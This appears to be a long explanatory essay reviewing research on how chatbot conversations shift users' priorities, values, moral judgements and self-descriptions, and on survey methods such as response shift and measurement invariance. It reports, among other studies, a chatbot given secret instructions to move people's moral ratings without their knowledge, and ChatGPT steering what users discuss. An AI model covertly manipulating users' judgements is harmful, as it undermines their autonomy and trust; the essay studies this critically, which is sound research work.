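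A nurse and a fisherman who both ask an ordinary question might therefore read about the same issues, but if they mention their jobs, one might read about hospitals and the other about fishing quotas. Geiß warns that users and chatbots could reinforce each other, so that people see more and more of what suits their side. His small survey of voters suggested that the effect was currently small, because few people used chatbots this way and most asked ordinary questions. The comparison looked only at what the chatbots wrote, so it doesn't show whether a nurse would come to consider hospitals more important.

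Around one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for political information in the 2024 election, according to the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* In *Don't ask AI for election advice*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) reported that one in ten of more than 1,000 people in the Netherlands were likely to ask AI for voting advice, while 77% were unlikely to.

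The large chatbot experiments of 2025 and 2026 measured opinions instead of issue importance. In *DeliberationBench*, 44% of participants who discussed American political issues with a language model said the conversation had changed their views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured changes in opinion among almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. For two of its three experiments, the researchers compiled 697 positions on political issues for people to discuss.

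Experiments like these could measure agenda-setting by adding one question. If people are randomly assigned an issue to discuss, the researcher can ask everyone a day later to name the country's most important problem. Suppose 7% of people who discussed immigration name it, compared with 5% of people who discussed something else. With about 5,000 people per issue, that difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the experiment wouldn't show which issues a chatbot brings up when people choose the topic themselves.

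### Conversations without a common agenda

In Chapel Hill, McCombs and Shaw could compare all the voters' answers with the same newspapers and broadcasts. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) suggest that the strong media effects of the 1980s and 1990s may have depended partly on such shared channels. But each chatbot user has a separate, private set of conversations, and researchers without access to them can't know what the assistant emphasised.

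Logged conversations could replace the media agenda, but counting their topics would not be enough, because users choose many of the topics. The invented figures below describe two managers who each had 12 conversations about handovers in a month. Both rated the importance of handovers from 0 to 10 before and after these conversations, without using the assistant.

| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
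| Conversations in which she raised handovers first | 11 | 2 |
| Conversations in which the assistant did | 1 | 10 |
| Importance before | 8 | 4 |
| Importance after | 8 | 7 |

After the month, both managers care about handovers and their logs mention them often, so their conversations match their priorities, as the news matched voters' concerns in Chapel Hill. But manager A brought her concern to the assistant, while manager B may have got hers from it. Researchers should also search the whole log for who raised the topic first, since users often follow a model's suggestions and may later bring up a topic it introduced weeks earlier.

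The assistant may have raised handovers with manager B only because they obviously caused the delays she described. To check this, a researcher could give her opening messages to a second assistant. If it also asks about handovers, her description probably prompted the question, but if it asks about vacancies, the emphasis on handovers came from the first assistant. This is a form of counterfactual exposure, although the comparison text has to answer the same user's message, because another manager's conversations would be about other problems.

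Comparing the first assistant's replies with the second's would also show what the first left out, which can't be seen from its log alone. Iyengar and colleagues removed stories as well as adding them, and an assistant that never mentions vacancies may affect the manager as much as one that keeps mentioning handovers.

To rule out other causes, the researcher would randomly assign managers to the two assistants. Some weeks after removing the assistants, the researcher would compare how each group rates handovers and vacancies, and how heavily it weighs them when judging the fictional team leaders.

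Sorting thousands of messages by topic used to require many coders. poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) describes a review by Frank Baumgartner, Shaun Bevan and Miklós Sebők of how automated classification has made larger projects possible. The classifier should not be the model whose influence is being studied, since it would probably apply the assistant's categories. People may be unwilling to share private conversations. Software on their computers could count the topics and send only the totals, but researchers could not then check its classifications.

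## Advice on dilemmas: which values gain weight after talking with an AI

News coverage can change which problems people consider important. A conversation with an AI might similarly change how much weight they give to values such as success, loyalty or tradition. Suppose the manager is offered a promotion in another city, but her partner wants to stay. She asks an assistant what to consider, and most of its reply is about her career. Even though the assistant recommended nothing, she may then give her career more weight in the decision.

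In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested for such an effect with 200 US adults. Each wrote advice on three real dilemmas that strangers had posted online. One poster had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where a partner was happy. Another, aged 18, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third had signed a lease on a home two hours away but provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability. All three dilemmas set personal goals against obligations to other people. Participants saw them in different orders.

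Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Unlike the chatbots in the defence budget study, which had a conclusion to argue for, these had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything or advocating any values. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. After each piece of advice, everyone answered a questionnaire about their values.

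### The value questionnaire and centring

The questionnaire presents short descriptions of people, and participants rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, gives the example "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which measures conformity. The version that Rahman and colleagues used covers 19 values, most of which fall into four groups:

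- Openness to change includes independence and excitement.
- Self-enhancement includes achievement and power.
- Conservation includes tradition, conformity and security.
- Self-transcendence includes caring for others and fairness.

The first two groups have a personal focus and the last two a social focus. To avoid asking the same questions three times, Rahman and colleagues split the 57 descriptions into three sets of 19, each with one description per value, and varied the order of the sets.

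Some people give high ratings to everything. Suppose Eva's average over the 19 descriptions is 5 and Finn's is 3.

| | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva's ratings | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Finn's ratings | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Either of them, after subtracting their own average | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Centring the ratings, by subtracting each person's average from each of their ratings, shows that Eva and Finn have the same priorities. Schwartz recommends studying relative priorities because most decisions involve a trade-off between values. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) objects that the average can be meaningful too, since someone who rates every value highly may be guided more by values in general. Some researchers therefore analyse the ratings with and without centring, as in *Social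 Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*.

Rahman and colleagues' main outcome does not depend on this choice. They combined the four groups into one score, weighted by the number of descriptions in each:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

For Eva, this is 32/7 − 55/10, or about −0.93, which means she gives more weight to social values. Centring doesn't change Finn's score, because a person's average adds equally to both halves of the formula and cancels out.

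Centring does affect the scores for the separate groups of values. After the chats, the centred score for self-transcendence fell because participants' average rating had risen, while their actual ratings of self-transcendence had changed little. Most of the shift towards personal focus came from higher ratings of self-enhancement, so participants had not become noticeably less concerned for others.

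These scores measure salience, meaning how much weight people give each value. They do not show whether anyone now groups dilemmas differently, for example by treating a move away from family as a career decision.

### A shift that faded by the next dilemma

Answering the questionnaire repeatedly could change people's scores whatever they read, so Rahman and colleagues compared changes between groups:

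effect = (chat group after − chat group before) − (reading group after − reading group before)

For example, if the chat group went from −0.4 to 0.1 and the reading group from −0.4 to −0.3, the effect would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The table shows the actual estimates immediately after the second dilemma.

| Chatbot | Effect on personal focus | d |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | +0.38 | 0.46 |
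| Gemini | +0.31 | 0.37 |

All three effects were statistically significant. They are not fully independent, because each uses the same 50 readers for comparison, and an unusual reading group would distort all three. How favourably participants rated their chatbot did not predict how far their values moved.

After the third dilemma, the estimates lay between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant. The session took a median of 29 minutes, and the third dilemma only about six, so the effect shrank quickly. But the 95% intervals, calculated from the published figures, extend about 0.26 points either side of each estimate, so a modest effect could have remained.

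The people who had talked to a chatbot also hadn't fully returned to their original priorities. In each chatbot group, the average profile of the four value groups was still about 60% as far from its starting point as after the chat, and in roughly the same direction. The readers had meanwhile drifted towards personal focus, which accounts for about a third of the narrowing between the groups. Perhaps giving advice on several such dilemmas has this effect on everyone, or perhaps the AI-written text affected the readers more slowly. A group that never encountered AI would have helped separate these explanations.

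The cause of the initial shift is also uncertain. People who chatted spent almost four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read a fixed text, and they had to write at least five messages. The chatbots, unlike the text, could also raise new considerations. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which earlier research has found in the output of language models. But they did not measure which values the chatbots emphasised in these conversations, so this explanation is untested.

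They also did not record which option participants recommended. Someone who has just advised a stranger to take the job may rate achievement higher to match that advice. If the chats did change the advice, the shift would matter even though it faded. A manager who turns down a promotion ten minutes after a chat can't always get it back when her priorities return to normal.

### Tracing the conversation in the advice

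Rahman and colleagues also checked whether participants' advice contained words and ideas from their own conversations. They compared each piece of advice with the chatbot's messages to its writer and with its messages to another participant about the same dilemma. This comparison, a form of counterfactual exposure, removes overlap that comes from the dilemma or the chatbot's usual vocabulary.

The share of distinct content words in the advice that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the participant's own conversation than for the other one. The advice was also closer in meaning to the participant's own conversation, as measured by text embeddings. The longest run of shared content words averaged only about one and a half words, so people were not copying sentences.

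They then removed from each set of messages' embedding the part shared with other participants' conversations, leaving what was specific to one person's chat. The advice was closer to what was specific to the participant's own chat than to what was specific to someone else's.

This method can overestimate the chatbot's influence because, as in the map task, users introduce some of the shared words themselves. Someone who asks about commuting, for example, will get a reply about commuting and may then mention it in the advice. The study allows a cleaner test because every chat began with the same prewritten question, so the chatbot's first reply could not reflect anything the participant had written. If participants' advice resembled the first reply they received more than a first reply another participant received, that would show that the chatbot had influenced them.

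The method can also underestimate the influence. Each chatbot sent very similar messages to everyone, and comparing two of its conversations removes whatever it told both people. If ChatGPT mentioned career growth to all 50 participants and all 50 then wrote about it, this measure would show no effect.

### Moving in the same direction without becoming more alike

Thousands of people can talk to the same chatbot and all move towards personal focus without their values becoming more alike. The invented scores below show how.

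| | Before | Everyone moves up by 0.4 | Everyone moves halfway to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Person 2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Highest minus lowest | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A group's average can rise by the same amount whether or not its members become more alike. To check whether they had, Rahman and colleagues measured how far each person's profile of values was from the average profile of the rest of their group. Straight after the chats, these distances had not shrunk significantly compared with those in the reading group.

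After the third dilemma, people who had used ChatGPT or Gemini had become more alike in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but not in which values they favoured. Part of the difference between them and the readers arose because the readers had become more varied.

Their advice did not become detectably more alike either. The dilemma accounted for 81% of the variation between texts on a two-dimensional map of their meaning, while the choice of chatbot or fixed text accounted for 0.6%. With 50 people per group, the study could have missed moderate homogenisation. Measuring only homogenisation would not have revealed the shift in values.

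### Moral judgements two weeks later

Other effects of chatbots seem to last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate from 1 to 9 how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

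The chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5 without telling people to change their rating. It asked about harm and irreversible consequences to make an act seem worse, and about motives and pressure to make it seem less bad. Two weeks later, 47 of the 53 participants rated the same acts again.

| | Before the chat | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
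| Chatbot encouraged leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot encouraged strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings appear to have moved in the chatbot's direction and stayed there. But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and very high and very low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again (regression to the mean). The average for the unrelated chats doesn't show this drift, because falls from high ratings and rises from low ones cancel out.

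Teng and colleagues therefore compared high ratings with high ratings and low with low. Immediately after the chats, only the ratings of acts that people had discussed with the persuading chatbot had changed significantly, which is good evidence of a short-term effect. Over the next two weeks, high ratings in the unrelated-chat condition fell too, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the difference between the two conditions shrank. The paper does not report how much was left. Teng and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that the persuasion lasted. Some of the effect may have lasted, but the table makes it look larger than it probably was.

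The chatbot's influence on judgements of immorality also did not reliably extend to punishment. When participants rated how much punishment each person deserved, the chatbot's overall effect was small at first and undetectable after two weeks. Someone could therefore come to see favouring a relative as less immoral but still want the same penalty for it.

### Self-descriptions that moved towards the chatbot's

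*AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how people describe their own personality. In the study, 92 Americans rated themselves on 20 traits, such as "cheerful" and "jealous", before and after talking with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as their proudest accomplishment, and half from a list of impersonal ones, such as colonising Mars. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged its answers.

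Each participant's total difference from GPT-4o is the sum of their differences on all 20 traits, with each trait scored from 0 to 1. After personal conversations, the average total fell from 4.19 to 3.83, a drop of about 1.8 points per trait on a scale from 0 to 100. After impersonal conversations, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not significant.

People who had discussed personal topics also became more alike. The average difference between two of them fell about 5%, from 5.32 to 5.07. We would expect this if people moved towards a common point, as in the last column of the invented example. But the significance test treated the 1,035 pairs as independent, although they came from only 46 people, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

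GPT-4o also described itself very favourably, with 87 out of 100 for "trustworthy" and 9 for "jealous", so anyone who thinks better of themselves after a conversation will usually move closer to its self-description. Talking to any listener about accomplishments and things to be grateful for, or writing about them in a diary, might also improve people's opinions of themselves.

Twelve of the 20 traits were favourable, and on four of these GPT-4o rated itself clearly lower than participants rated themselves. These four are a partial test, because participants who came to think better of themselves would move further from GPT-4o's ratings. Across all 92 participants, average self-ratings moved towards GPT-4o's on "affectionate" and "loyal" and away from them on "generous" and "organized", all by two points or less, which doesn't favour either explanation. A chatbot with a less flattering personality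 would be a better test.

Li and colleagues measured self-descriptions only right after the chat, so their experiment can't show whether the change would have faded, as the effect on value priorities did, or lasted, as some shifts in moral judgements did.

### Intent, outcome or timing

The difference in value priorities between the chat groups and the reading group had almost disappeared after about six minutes, while some of the effect on moral ratings may have lasted two weeks. The length of the delay can't explain this contrast, because a longer delay should leave a smaller effect.

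The persuading chatbot had a target for every rating and could spend five minutes arguing for it, while Rahman and colleagues' chatbots had no target and covered both sides. People may remember a case for one side better than a balanced discussion. Several studies of chatbots meant to change people's views have found lasting effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found effects on people's moral inclinations after two weeks, although the inclination to judge acts by duties and rules had weakened by then.

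Intent does not guarantee a lasting effect, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) recontacted 2,782 people 5 to 10 months after political conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A lasting effect may not require one-sided argument. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), reflective conversations with an AI made 400 participants more willing in general to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was as large after two weeks as at first (standardised effect 0.41). These conversations still had a purpose, since the study tested whether they would increase humility.

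The studies also measured different outcomes. A value questionnaire measures how people describe themselves in general, while Teng and colleagues asked about particular acts. But the humility study found that general self-descriptions can also stay changed, and Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise without AI whose effects on value priorities were detectable four weeks later. That exercise, like the persuading chatbot, was designed to produce the change.

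The studies also differed in what they showed participants at the later test. Teng and colleagues tested retention by showing participants the same acts again, which could remind them of what the chatbot had said. Rahman and colleagues ran something closer to a transfer test, because they gave participants a new dilemma that could bring other values to mind. The effect on value priorities may therefore have failed to carry over to a new dilemma rather than faded with time. The effect on moral ratings might also have failed to carry over if the acts had been new.

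An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning people to a persuading chatbot, a non-directive one or a fixed text, and later testing everyone on both the old dilemma and a new one. Half of each group would take the test after six minutes and half after two weeks, so that a difference in delay could not be mistaken for a difference between chatbots. If intent matters most, the persuading chatbot's effect should last longer on both dilemmas. If reminders matter most, both chatbots' effects should last on the old dilemma and be weak on the new one.

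## Weeks of conversation, and survey questions whose meaning changes

Most of the chatbot experiments described so far lasted a single session, but the manager talks to her assistant for weeks. A few studies have followed people for that long. None of them asked participants to sort cases, though some collected texts that might show a change in categories. They also relied on repeating the same questions, and over several weeks a question can change meaning for the person answering it.

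In Talk2AI, Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italian adults talk with a chatbot once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model. Each person also kept to one topic throughout: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation.

Every session lasted ten exchanges and began with a message of at least 50 words from the participant. The chatbot had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in that first message, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. The website also suggested ways to challenge the chatbot, such as asking whether it was sure. The conversations were therefore more like debates than like the manager's requests for help.

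After each session, participants answered five questions:

- How convinced are you of your initial arguments, from 1 to 100?
- How much has this conversation changed your opinion on the topic?
- How much did it feel like talking with a human?
- If you had €100, how much would you keep instead of donating it to an association that deals with the topic?
- What do you think about the topic now? (at least 50 words)

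In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report that answers to the four numerical questions typically moved by only about 10 points from one session to the next. People who were highly convinced after the first session rarely became much less so. Ratings of opinion change varied more, and many were between 60 and 90. After one conversation about climate change, a participant gave 100 for conviction and 50 for opinion change. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that the opinion-change question mainly captures a feeling of having been influenced.

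The stable conviction ratings are weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the ratings can't show whether that conversation changed it. They also wrote a new opening message every week, and "initial arguments" could mean the arguments in that week's message. Someone who changed her mind completely in week 2 could open week 3 with new arguments and rate her conviction at 100 both times.

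The ratings of opinion change have other weaknesses. Talk2AI had no comparison group without AI, so we can't tell how much people's opinions would have changed if they had only written about the topic every week. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, as Glickman and Sharot found in a task with moving dots. The word "only" in the paper's title is based on the finding that people with certain traits, such as greater trust in language models, reported more opinion change. But people who trust chatbots may just be more willing to credit them with influence. Participants may also have been unusually receptive from the start, because only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions.

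### Eight texts from each participant

The opening and closing texts could reveal more than the ratings. Each participant wrote eight, 6,160 in all, and Carrillo and colleagues have published them. Coders who did not know the week or the chatbot could classify what kind of problem each text describes. A participant might describe health misinformation, for instance, as a problem of gullible individuals, social media companies, schools or public spending.

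The opening messages are more useful than the closing texts. The week 1 message is the only text participants wrote before any conversation in the study. They wrote the later opening messages about a week after the previous conversation and before the chatbot had replied, so these messages can test retention. Participants wrote the closing texts right after the chat, so those texts may just repeat it.

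In one exchange about health misinformation, the chatbot wrote that the real problem was a lack of structural investment. If the participant opened the next session by blaming underfunding, she might have adopted the chatbot's framing, or she may have thought of underfunding herself, since the chatbot was responding to her own points about the national health service. Comparing her opening messages from before and after that exchange would help show which happened.

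Random assignment would allow a stronger test. If people who talked with Claude and people who talked with DeepSeek described maths anxiety as a teaching problem equally often in week 1, but the Claude group did so more often in week 4, the difference between the chatbots would be the likely cause. With only about 64 people for each combination of topic and chatbot, the test would miss small differences. It would also miss any frame that all four chatbots share.

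Participants may not have written all of the texts themselves. One published closing text gives a textbook definition of climate change followed by a bulleted list of causes, and looks as if someone pasted it from a website or a chatbot. Researchers would have to remove such texts before coding the rest. They would also have to find out which Mistral model participants used, because one paper names Mistral Large and the other names a much smaller model.

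### Three years of ChatGPT logs

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use, whereas Talk2AI participants discussed a set topic under unusual rules. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries, who requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. The logs contain 825,672 exchanges in 138,231 conversations between December 2022 and January 2026. Users had been active for almost two years on average. Most conversations took place before the study began collecting data, so users had little reason to behave differently for the researchers.

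Karnam and colleagues looked for conversational steering. They counted an exchange as steered if ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for information and the user went along with it. This happened in 18.3% of exchanges. In 24.6%, ChatGPT made a suggestion that the user didn't follow, and in the remaining 57.1% it made none. Users therefore followed about 43% of its suggestions.

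The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% later. But a longer conversation gives the user more chances to follow one. If users follow a suggestion in one of every ten exchanges, the probability that they follow at least one is 1 − 0.9² = 19% in a conversation of two exchanges and 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% in a conversation of six. Steered conversations became longer after the release of GPT-4o. Karnam and colleagues suggest that steering prolongs conversations, but longer conversations could also account for part of the fourfold rise. The labels are also imperfect, since GPT-4o assigned them and matched human coders on 75% of a sample.

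Users can also follow a suggestion without adopting a category. If ChatGPT asks the manager how many people are on her team and she answers "seven", the exchange counts as steered. The rise in steered exchanges is better evidence about exposure, because ChatGPT now more often influences what users discuss next and so has more opportunities to draw attention to some considerations. Users also discussed a wider range of topics over time, most commonly health and finance.

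Researchers could use logs like these to look for carry-over, because when the manager opens a new conversation, she describes her problem before the assistant has said anything about it. They could check whether she starts using "communication problem" in these openings only after the assistant has used the phrase, and whether she applies it to new kinds of delay. But the logs only show how she describes the delays to the assistant, not to her colleagues.

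### A diary study and a four-week trial

Fan and Liu (2025), in *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, combined conversation logs with diaries. Sixteen adults in China with mild to moderate emotional distress talked with Baidu's Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks. They wrote about any new insights afterwards and gave a final interview in week 6. The overlap between their words and the chatbot's rose from 14.8% in week 1 to 31.6% in week 4. By then, a quarter of them wrote that the chatbot had given them a new way to see a difficulty, such as treating a conflict at work as an opportunity to practise being assertive.

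Someone who now treats conflicts as practice may well have changed categories, but the chatbot may not have caused the change. The study had no comparison group, and distressed people often feel better after a few weeks anyway. One participant said the weekly typing itself had forced them to organise their worries, which a paper diary might also have done. Fan and Liu also report that people who found the chatbot more empathic adopted more of its language (r = 0.44, p = 0.04), but with 16 people, a correlation of that size has a two-sided p-value of about 0.09.

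In Fan and Liu's study, participants' scores on a scale of how they make sense of difficult events rose from 23.8 to 28.4. It is unclear whether this change carried over after the conversations ended, because the paper gives two dates for the second test. The description of the method puts it in week 6, two weeks after the last conversation, but the results put it in week 4, when the conversations were still going on.

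In a much larger trial from MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial did not measure whether people adopted the chatbot's words, sorted problems differently or gave different weight to considerations, and it had no group without a chatbot. But its design would suit such measurements. A sorting task at the start and end could have shown whether people who spent four weeks discussing personal topics came to organise them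 differently from people who discussed impersonal ones.

### Equal answers with different meanings

Suppose a patient rates her health at 7 out of 10 before chemotherapy. By the end of treatment, one flight of stairs exhausts her, but she now compares herself with other patients on the ward and again answers 7. Her score is the same although her health is worse, because her idea of good health has changed. Quality-of-life researchers call this a response shift, a change in what a question means to a person that affects how they answer it.

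The manager's two answers about hiring could similarly differ in meaning. Before her conversations with the assistant, "yes" may have meant that a staff shortage was causing the delays. Afterwards, it may only mean that another engineer would be useful. Quality-of-life researchers usually want to separate response shift from the change in health they are trying to measure, but for a researcher studying an AI's influence, the change in meaning may be the main finding.

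Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the idea to research on organisations. In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and colleagues distinguished three kinds of change. In alpha change, the thing being measured changes and people rate it on the same scale as before. In beta change, the scale people use stretches or shrinks. In gamma change, people understand the thing differently, so measurements before and after are no longer of quite the same thing.

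In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed a typology that is now widely used in health research. Suppose the manager rates communication in her team from 1 to 10 before and after a month with the assistant. Her answer could shift in three ways:

- Recalibration is a change in her internal standard. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a man who rates his back pain at 5, then suffers the far worse pain of a kidney stone and rates the same back pain at 3. The manager might similarly read the assistant's descriptions of perfect handovers and give her team's unchanged handovers a lower mark.
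- Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of the concept matters. Handovers might now count for more in her rating, and meetings for less.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the concept includes. She might now treat an unfilled vacancy as a failure of communication, because nobody told the recruiters how urgent it was.

Of these, reconceptualisation is closest to a change in categories, while reprioritisation resembles a change in salience. The two can be hard to separate in practice. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 interview-based and mixed-method health studies, found that they commonly occurred together.

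The then-test is a simple way to look for recalibration. George Howard and colleagues proposed it in 1979 after a training course meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, yet said in interviews that it had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the course had changed participants' standards. In a then-test, people rate their present state and then use their present standards to re-rate their state at the start. If the manager gave communication a 7 both at the start and now, but now thinks it deserved only a 5 at the start, communication has improved by two points and her standard has become stricter by two.

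The then-test depends on memory, and people often reconstruct the past to fit their expectations. A manager who believes the assistant must have helped may remember the earlier communication as worse than it was. A researcher could then mistake the manager's faith in the assistant for a change in her standards.

### Measurement invariance

In 2005, Frans Oort proposed a statistical test that does not rely on memory but requires several questions about each concept. A questionnaire has measurement invariance over time if people's answers keep the same relationship to the underlying concept at both sittings. A change in that relationship may be due to response shift.

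Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, explain the method for non-statisticians. It treats the concept as a factor, an unobserved quantity that influences the answers to several questions. For each question, the average answer in a group is:

μ = τ + λκ

Here κ is the factor mean, the group's average level of the concept. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the factor rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the average answer when the factor is zero. Each kind of change corresponds to a different part of the equation.

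| Kind of change | Older name | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Real change in the concept | Alpha | Factor mean κ |
| Recalibration | Beta | Intercept τ |
| Reprioritisation | Sometimes included in beta | Size of a loading λ |
| Reconceptualisation | Gamma | Which questions have a loading other than zero |

The older names do not match exactly. For example, in *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample*, Jabrayilov, Emons and colleagues (2017) count changes in both loadings and intercepts as beta change.

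Suppose several hundred managers rate their teams' updates, meetings and handovers from 1 to 10, before and after a month with the assistant. The researcher sets the starting factor mean to 0. Suppose all three intercepts are then 6 and all three loadings are 1. If communication really improves by half a unit and nothing else changes, the average answer to each question should be 6 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5.

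| Question | Before | Expected after | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are updates clear? | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Are meetings useful? | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Are handovers on time? | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The answers about updates and meetings fit a real improvement of 0.5. The answer about handovers fits the same improvement only if its intercept has fallen to 4.5, because 4.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5.0. One explanation for the fall is that the managers now expect more of handovers. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would conclude that nothing had happened.

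Averages alone can't reveal a change in loadings, so the method also uses covariances, which measure how strongly the answers to two questions rise and fall together across people. In a simple model with one factor, the covariance of two questions is the product of their loadings and the factor's variance. If the loadings and the variance all start at 1, each pair of questions has a covariance of 1. If the loading for the handovers question then rises to 1.5, that question's covariances with updates and meetings also rise to 1.5, while the covariance between updates and meetings stays at 1. This pattern would suggest reprioritisation.

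To look for reconceptualisation, the researcher could add a question about whether the team has enough people. If its loading on the communication factor rises from zero to 0.8 over a month, managers may have started to treat staffing as part of communication. Alternatively, poor communication may have driven people to leave, which would link staffing and communication in the teams themselves without any change in how managers think.

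Oort's procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a model in which the same questions belong to the same factors at both sittings, but the loadings and intercepts may differ.
2. Require all loadings and intercepts to be equal at both sittings. If the model now fits the data significantly worse, at least one of them has probably changed.
3. Allow them to differ one at a time, and keep the changes that clearly improve the fit and make sense.
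4. Compare the factor means, taking those changes into account, to estimate the real change in the concept.

The test can also show that response shift hardly matters. *Longitudinal measurement invariance in prospective oral health-related quality of life assessment* found that a dental questionnaire worked the same way at both sittings. The estimated change was similar in the underlying factor (−0.37 standard deviations) and the ordinary summary score (−0.34).

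Carrillo and colleagues ran this kind of test on two Talk2AI questionnaires, one about trust in language models and one about enjoyment of demanding thinking, and concluded that both had kept their meaning over the four weeks. They used the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1. Verdam and colleagues describe values above 0.95 as relatively good, and treat a fall of more than 0.01 after adding equality requirements as evidence against equality. When Carrillo and colleagues required equal intercepts, the index fell by 0.010 for trust and 0.011 for enjoyment of thinking. They accepted both falls because they had set the tolerance at 0.011. The trust questionnaire also fitted poorly before they added any requirements, with an index of 0.891. Trust may therefore have meant something slightly different to participants by week 4.

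Carrillo and colleagues could not have run the test on conviction or opinion change, because they asked only one question about each. The finding that convictions were stable therefore depends on the untested assumption that participants understood the question the same way every week.

### Separating real change from changed meaning

The intercept for handovers could have fallen because managers became stricter, or because handovers happened later while updates and meetings improved. Verdam and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for pain. If patients' pain ratings fall more than their ratings of other symptoms, the patients may have got used to the pain, or a drug may have relieved it. Both would produce the same statistical result, so the researchers recommend using knowledge of the patients and their treatment to interpret it.

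The averages in the example also fit a different account, in which communication became worse by one unit and the managers' standard for handovers stayed the same. The intercept for handovers is then still 6, so the expected answer is 6 − 1 = 5, as observed. If managers became more lenient about updates and meetings, raising both intercepts to 7.5, the expected answers are 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, also as observed. Researchers therefore can't tell from these averages whether communication improved or deteriorated. They usually prefer the account with fewer changes, but an assistant could easily change how managers judge two things rather than one.

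If the managers became equally strict about all three questions, the test would not detect it. Suppose communication improved by 0.5 but every intercept fell by 1. All three averages would fall to 5.5, and a researcher would conclude that communication had worsened by 0.5 with no response shift. The method works only if some questions keep their meaning, and an assistant that the managers consult about every part of their work might change the meaning of all of them.

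Searching for changed loadings and intercepts also involves judgement. Verdam and colleagues acknowledge that freeing one parameter can make it unnecessary to free another, so researchers who proceed in a different order may reach different conclusions. They advise trying several orders and checking which changes keep appearing. A researcher could reduce the need for judgement by predicting, before seeing the data, which questions the assistant is likely to affect.

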